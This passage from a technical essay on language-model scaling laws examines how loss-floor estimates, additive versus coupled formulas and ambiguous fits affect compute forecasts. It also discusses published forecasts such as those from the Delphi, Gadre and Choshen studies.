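Like ordinary pretraining, the solvable models train on each example once and learn strong regularities before weak ones, but they are otherwise very different. They are linear, minimise squared error, and use plain SGD instead of AdamW. Their features are fixed in advance, whereas a transformer learns its own. Lin and colleagues list the linear model and the optimiser among the limitations of their work. Paquette and colleagues knew the true limiting values of their exponents, but warn that the measured exponents were still drifting at the largest sizes they could simulate in a day on one GPU.

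The models justify expecting power laws. They also make it reasonable to study the size term with plentiful data and the data term with a large model, because the sum, the maximum and the coupled law agree at those extremes. They don't justify adding the terms between the extremes, where developers choose their training runs. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the size and data terms of the 70-billion-parameter model are 0.082 and 0.074 nats, so their sum is 0.156 and their maximum is 0.082. A theorem that holds up to a factor of two allows either value, and the difference between them is more than four times the reduction in loss that doubling the model's training data would bring.

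## The loss floor and predictions for larger runs

The theories behind the additive form describe how quickly the loss above the floor shrinks, but they give no value for the floor, E, in natural text, so researchers have to estimate it from training runs. The coefficients A and B vary more from fit to fit, but errors in them mostly cancel against errors in the exponents. An error in E isn't offset in this way at large scale. It doesn't affect the best split of compute between parameters and tokens, but it matters a great deal for predicting the loss of a larger run.

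### Small errors in loss, large errors in compute

As a run grows, the size and data terms shrink and the floor makes up more of the predicted loss. In Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla runs, the floor is 72% of the predicted loss for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, 92% for Chinchilla itself, and 96% for a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and training tokens.

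The floor in that refit is 0.12 nats higher than the published one. The two sets of constants predict almost the same loss for the 1-billion-parameter model, but their predictions differ by 0.05 nats for Chinchilla and by 0.08 nats for the model ten times as large. Under the published constants, a developer aiming for a loss of 1.80 nats would need about 12 times Chinchilla's parameters and tokens. Under the refit, no model could reach that loss, because it is below the floor.

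Suppose a team keeps the tokens-per-parameter ratio fixed, and α equals β. The two terms then merge, and the loss depends only on compute:

L = E + c/C^η, with η = α/2.

Here c combines A, B and the ratio. Solving for C gives the compute needed to reach a target loss:

C = [c/(L − E)]^(1/η).

In the refit, α and β are nearly equal and η is about 0.18, so halving the distance to the floor takes roughly 50 times as much compute (2^(1/η)). Chinchilla's loss is 0.156 nats above the refitted floor, where a 1% error in the predicted loss corresponds to slightly more than a doubling of compute and a 4% error to about a fiftyfold increase. Most studies report errors as a percentage of the loss, which makes forecasts look much more precise than they are for deciding how much compute to buy.

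### Floors fitted to the same runs

The table collects floors from fits to four sets of runs. If the runs determined the floor, fits to the same set would agree.

| Runs | Fit | Floor E |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | Published, stopped too early | 1.69 |
| Chinchilla, 240 runs | Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 |
| Chinchilla, 245 runs | Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.89 |
| Chinchilla, 217 runs | Czech and colleagues, Huber penalty | 1.83 |
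| Chinchilla, 217 runs | Czech and colleagues, squared errors | 1.91 |
| OpenEuroLLM | Additive / coupled | 1.42 / 1.03 |
| SK-Grid, full grid | Additive / coupled | 1.75 / 1.14 |
| SK-Grid, cheap edges only | Additive / coupled | 2.16 / 1.18 |
| Farseer, full grid | Additive / coupled | 0.45 / 0.03 |
| Farseer, cheap edges only | Additive / coupled | 0.59 / 0.05 |

The Farseer floors look low partly because that collection measures loss in bits per character. With the additive constants included, the predicted losses range from about 0.7 to 1.5 across the grid. Lowering the floor from 0.45 to 0.03 therefore moves more than half of the best model's loss from the floor to the terms that shrink with scale.

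The estimated loss floor depends most on the choice of formula. It varies by less than 0.1 nats among the converged additive fits to the Chinchilla runs, but replacing the additive formula with the coupled law lowers it by 0.4 nats on the OpenEuroLLM runs and by 0.6 nats on SK-Grid.

The additive floor also depends heavily on which runs go into the fit. On SK-Grid, fitting only the cheap edges raises it from 1.75 to 2.16, which can't be right. The coupled law, fitted to the full grid, predicted the three largest runs to within 0.7% on average, and it puts their losses at about 2.08 nats. Real models had already gone below the supposed floor. (That fit had also reached the search's upper limit for A.)

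### Why a slow decline looks like a floor

In each pair of fits in the table, the coupled law has the lower floor. Videau and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between the floor and the coupling exponent k. With unlimited data, the coupled law becomes

L = E + A^k/N^(kα),

so the loss falls towards the floor with an exponent of kα instead of α. With their SK-Grid constants, kα is 0.23 and the corresponding exponent for data is 0.20. The additive fit to the same runs has exponents of 0.34 and 0.31. As in the refits of the Chinchilla runs, the slow decline to a low floor and the faster decline to a high one look almost the same over the sizes that a team can afford to train.

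The table gives predictions beyond those sizes. The values are approximate because they use the average constants from the two full-grid fits, and they assume 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Tokens | Additive form | Coupled law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.17 | 2.07 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.97 | 1.77 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.86 | 1.53 |
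| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.75 | 1.14 |

The laws agree in the middle of the grid, although their loss floors differ by 0.61 nats. At 10 billion parameters, about the size of the largest models the team trained, the coupled law was much closer to the measured losses. Nobody has trained these models at the sizes in the last three rows. The additive law predicts that a model needs 70 billion parameters to reach a loss of 1.97 nats, while the coupled law predicts about 18 billion, a fifteenfold difference in compute.

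Videau and colleagues don't believe that the Farseer floor is actually close to zero. None of their runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is constant. Fitting the coupled law pushes the estimate of E down, while fitting the additive form pushes it up.

Larger experiments wouldn't settle this question soon. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the size term falls to 0.01 nats only at about 30 trillion parameters, and the data term only at about 340 trillion tokens. Training such a model would take about 6 × 10^28 operations, about 20 million times the largest equal-compute budget in the Chinchilla study.

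### Many fits with nearly the same error

Even with the additive form and a fixed set of runs, very different constants can fit almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) studies it in scaling laws and points out that Approach 3 returns a single fit, without showing how much better another could be or which others are nearly as good.

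Their alternative is a search that can prove a fit is close to the best possible. It relies on rewriting the additive form as

L = E + P·p^s + Q·q^t,

where s = ln(N/N_min) and t = ln(D/D_min) measure how far a run is above the smallest model and the smallest amount of text in the set. P and Q are the size and data terms at those smallest values, and p = e^(−α) and q = e^(−β). Since s and t are never negative, raising any of the five constants can only raise the predicted loss of a run. The search then works as follows:

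1. Take a box of constants, meaning a range for each of the five. The lowest value of every constant gives the lowest loss that any fit in the box can predict for a run, and the highest values give the highest.
2. Compare this range with the measured loss of each run. If a box predicts between 2.6 and 2.9 nats for a run that measured 2.5, every fit in the box is off by at least 0.1 on that run.
3. Combine these unavoidable errors over all the runs. This gives a lower limit on the error of every fit in the box.
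4. Discard the box if its lower limit is worse than the best fit so far. Otherwise cut it in half along its widest side and repeat.

The search stops when no remaining box could improve on the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance. This guarantees that the best fit is within that tolerance of the optimum, but only over the ranges of constants searched. In the worst case, the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of constants.

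A variant of the search finds the highest and lowest losses that nearly optimal fits predict for a larger run. Mlodozeniec and Frei illustrate it by fitting a law with three constants, E + A/C^α, to ten artificial measurements between 10^17 and 10^21 operations, with 2% noise. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest run, two fits whose errors differed by less than 0.12% gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed 75-fold. Mlodozeniec and Frei designed this example to be ambiguous by joining two power laws with different exponents.

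They also tested four real sets of runs: 149 from Apple, 133 from Meta's Llama 3 figure, 123 from the Chinchilla study and 81 from Delphi, an open set of models trained for scaling research. For each set, they fitted the additive form by Approach 3 with 3,125 starting points. Among other constants with the same or lower error, they then looked for those that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the set's largest compute and 20 tokens per parameter. Depending on the set, these two extreme fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

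Part of that range comes from poor optimisation. Mlodozeniec and Frei used a certified search and found that the errors of the Approach 3 fits were between 2% and 180% above the minimum. A better starting fit would rule out some of the alternatives, and denser grids of starting points generally narrowed the range. But the true range may also be wider, because proving the exact range for five constants would have taken too much computation, and the ordinary local search they used instead may have missed more extreme values.

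The range is also not a confidence interval, because it gives the two extremes without showing how plausible they are and doesn't account for noise in the measured losses. Mlodozeniec and Frei list this omission of noise as a limitation. With noise, the true constants could have a somewhat higher error than the best fit and so lie outside the range.

The error measure used for fitting may also affect forecasts. Mlodozeniec and Frei report anecdotally that minimising errors in the logarithm of the loss extrapolates better than minimising squared errors in the loss itself, which is what Czech and colleagues do.

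### Forecasts that came true

Several teams have nonetheless predicted the losses of much larger runs accurately. An early example is a study of over-training by Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. Over-training means using more tokens than the compute-optimal number. The team assumed that α = β and rewrote the additive form in terms of compute and the ratio M = D/N:

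L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η))/C^η,

with η = α/2, a = 6^η·A and b = 6^η·B. At fixed compute, a higher ratio means a smaller model and more text, so the part with a grows and the part with b shrinks.

A fit of the four constants to only five small models trained on the RedPajama text collection predicted the loss of two much larger models on C4 text, each to within 0.7%. Four of the small models had 11 million to 411 million parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, and the fifth had 11 million parameters and 320 tokens per parameter. One of the larger models had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 900 billion tokens (640 per parameter), which took 300 times the compute of the five small runs together. The other had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 138 billion tokens (20 per parameter).

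Fitting four constants to five losses leaves almost no data to check the fit itself, so the evidence comes from the two large models. The second forecast was not fully blind, because the team had already seen that the trend through its chosen small models came close to the losses of models with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters at that ratio. Under the refitted Chinchilla constants, a 0.7% error at 6.9 billion parameters corresponds to slightly over 25% more compute.

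Gadre and colleagues also found that the loss above the floor fell at about the same rate at every ratio from 20 to 640 tokens per parameter. This fits the additive form with equal exponents, but it isn't evidence against an interaction, because the coupled law with equal exponents also predicts the same rate at every ratio, with kη in place of η. Their law failed at 5 tokens per parameter, where losses departed from the trend. Its prediction errors were also often large for models trained on English web text and tested on code, but not for those tested on German text.

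Developers usually care more about performance on tasks than about loss, so Gadre and colleagues fitted a second curve, in which the average error on 17 tasks falls towards a limit as the loss falls. Together, the two curves predicted the average task error of the 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 0.05%, but predictions for four individual tasks were off by 5% to 26%. The prediction of the average was also sensitive to which models were included in the second fit. Leaving out a single model with 1.4 billion parameters raised the prediction's error from 0.05% to 10.64%.

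### Fits to published models

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, tested the additive form more broadly, on 485 published models that other teams had trained for other purposes. The models came from more than 40 families, and those within a family share an architecture and training text but differ in size and number of training tokens. For each family, Choshen et al. fitted the additive form to the smaller models and predicted the loss of the largest one, averaged over the later part of its training.

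Their best error was typically 4%, compared with an average of 18% for a baseline that assumed the large model would be no better than the best small one. They consider 4% good enough because they found no widely adopted model change with a smaller benefit, and because retraining the same model from a different random start can change the loss by up to 3.5%. This is a lenient standard for planning compute, since a 4% difference in loss at Chinchilla's scale corresponds to about a fiftyfold difference in compute. The standard also reflects the noisy mixture of published models, whereas different random seeds changed the loss by only about 0.1% in the OpenEuroLLM runs.

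All five constants differed widely between model families, but A tended to rise with α and B with β. Choshen and colleagues suggest that the formula may need fewer free constants than people assume. The same correlations appear when teams refit a single set of runs, so they may partly come from the fitting.

They then tried to predict the loss of larger models in a new family from a single small one. They took A and α from Muennighoff and colleagues' earlier work and estimated only E, B and β from checkpoints saved partway through training. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, this predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter version to within 1%. For OPT, an older family from Meta, predictions for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 37% when based on the 8.7-billion-parameter model, 25% with the 13-billion model and 15% with the 30-billion model.

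The method depends on the borrowed constants being right. Checkpoints of a single model all have the same N, so they determine only the sum E + A/N^α, and the estimate of the floor E depends on the borrowed size term A/N^α. If that term is wrong, the floor estimate is wrong too, and the prediction error grows with the difference in size between the small and large models, as it did for OPT.

Checkpoints also give each run many measurements instead of one. Choshen and colleagues found that using them greatly improved the fits, as long as they dropped roughly the first tenth of training. About a third of the way through training, a model's own losses so far were enough to estimate its final loss. Li and colleagues, who surveyed scaling-law papers and ran their own tests, found that checkpoints sometimes made the fits more stable, but the effect was unreliable and depended on other fitting choices.

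### Why the same runs can be ambiguous and still forecast well

The strictest published test comes from the Delphi models, which the open-source Marin project trained. According to marin-community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one of these models, the team registered a forecast for its largest run in advance, so it couldn't have chosen a fit to match the result. That run trained a 25-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens, using about 10^23 operations. The forecast, based on runs with 300 times less compute, was within 0.2% of the final loss.

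Yet Delphi is also one of the four sets in which Mlodozeniec and Frei found equally good fits that differ at least 14-fold in compute, at almost exactly the scale of this run. The two results are compatible because the team's method could lead to an accurate forecast even though the small runs did not rule out the other fits. Another team could have fitted the same losses just as closely and made a much worse forecast.

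The Delphi team made the problem easier by setting rules for how everything else changes with scale. Its recipe assigns a model configuration to each compute budget and lowers the learning rate as the number of tokens grows. Its optimiser keeps the size of each weight matrix constant, so the team didn't need weight decay. For the large runs, the team used the split of compute it had identified as best from the small runs. With these rules, the excess loss from poor settings is less likely to grow with scale and distort the trend.

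Runs at a single ratio can't separate A from B, but a forecast at that ratio needs only their combined effect. The coupled law simplifies in the same way, so the choice between the two laws matters less. Videau and colleagues fitted a separate power law in compute at each ratio. These fits did well near the best ratio, but their average error rose to 1.32% at ratios of 7 or less, where models have too little text for their size.

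The wide range of ratios that makes a grid best for estimating all five constants therefore does not always make it best for forecasting a particular run. If the additive form is wrong at the extremes, a fit to such a grid may lose accuracy near the best ratio to reduce errors at the extremes. This would explain why the additive law missed the largest SK-Grid runs by 5% at only about ten times the compute of the largest run in the grid, while the Delphi forecast missed by 0.2% at 300 times the compute.

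Accuracy still depends on how far a prediction extends beyond the data. The error of Merrill and colleagues' law for transformers was six times as large at 32 billion parameters as at 7 billion. An error in the floor has little effect on predictions for a modest step in scale, at a ratio and with a recipe that the small runs already cover. Forecasts many orders of magnitude beyond the data, or of the lowest loss that any model could reach, depend almost entirely on the floor.

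### Forecasting next year's models

All of these forecasts assume that the training text, architecture and recipe stay fixed, but developers change all three every year. If a formula with fixed constants fully determined loss, two models with the same compute and the same split between parameters and tokens would have the same loss, even if they were trained years apart.

In recent years, however, algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, which used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. His statement is about capabilities, which also depend on reinforcement learning after pretraining. Kaplan calls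 pretraining loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be when pretraining ends, but it doesn't include the effect of that later training.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that the loss of OpenAI's models on held-out text from the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The faster yearly drop is as large as Chinchilla's entire loss above the refitted floor. This comparison is rough because the test texts differ and the OpenAI models also vary in compute.

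Some improvements leave the floor unchanged. If a new optimiser gets as much out of one token as the old one got out of two, the data term falls by 22% under the refitted constants. Other improvements, such as training text that better matches the test text, can lower the floor, so the refitted Chinchilla floor of 1.82 nats is not a limit on what later models can reach on the same test.

Small changes in code can matter as much as new methods. Choshen and colleagues note that two versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, released before and after its developers fixed inconsistencies in their code, differ in loss by 40%. Extrapolating from the first version would not have predicted the second version's loss. The Delphi team avoided this problem by using the same recipe from its smallest run to its largest. A developer planning a run a year ahead would have to either freeze the recipe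 and give up a year of improvements, or forecast the effect of those improvements separately.
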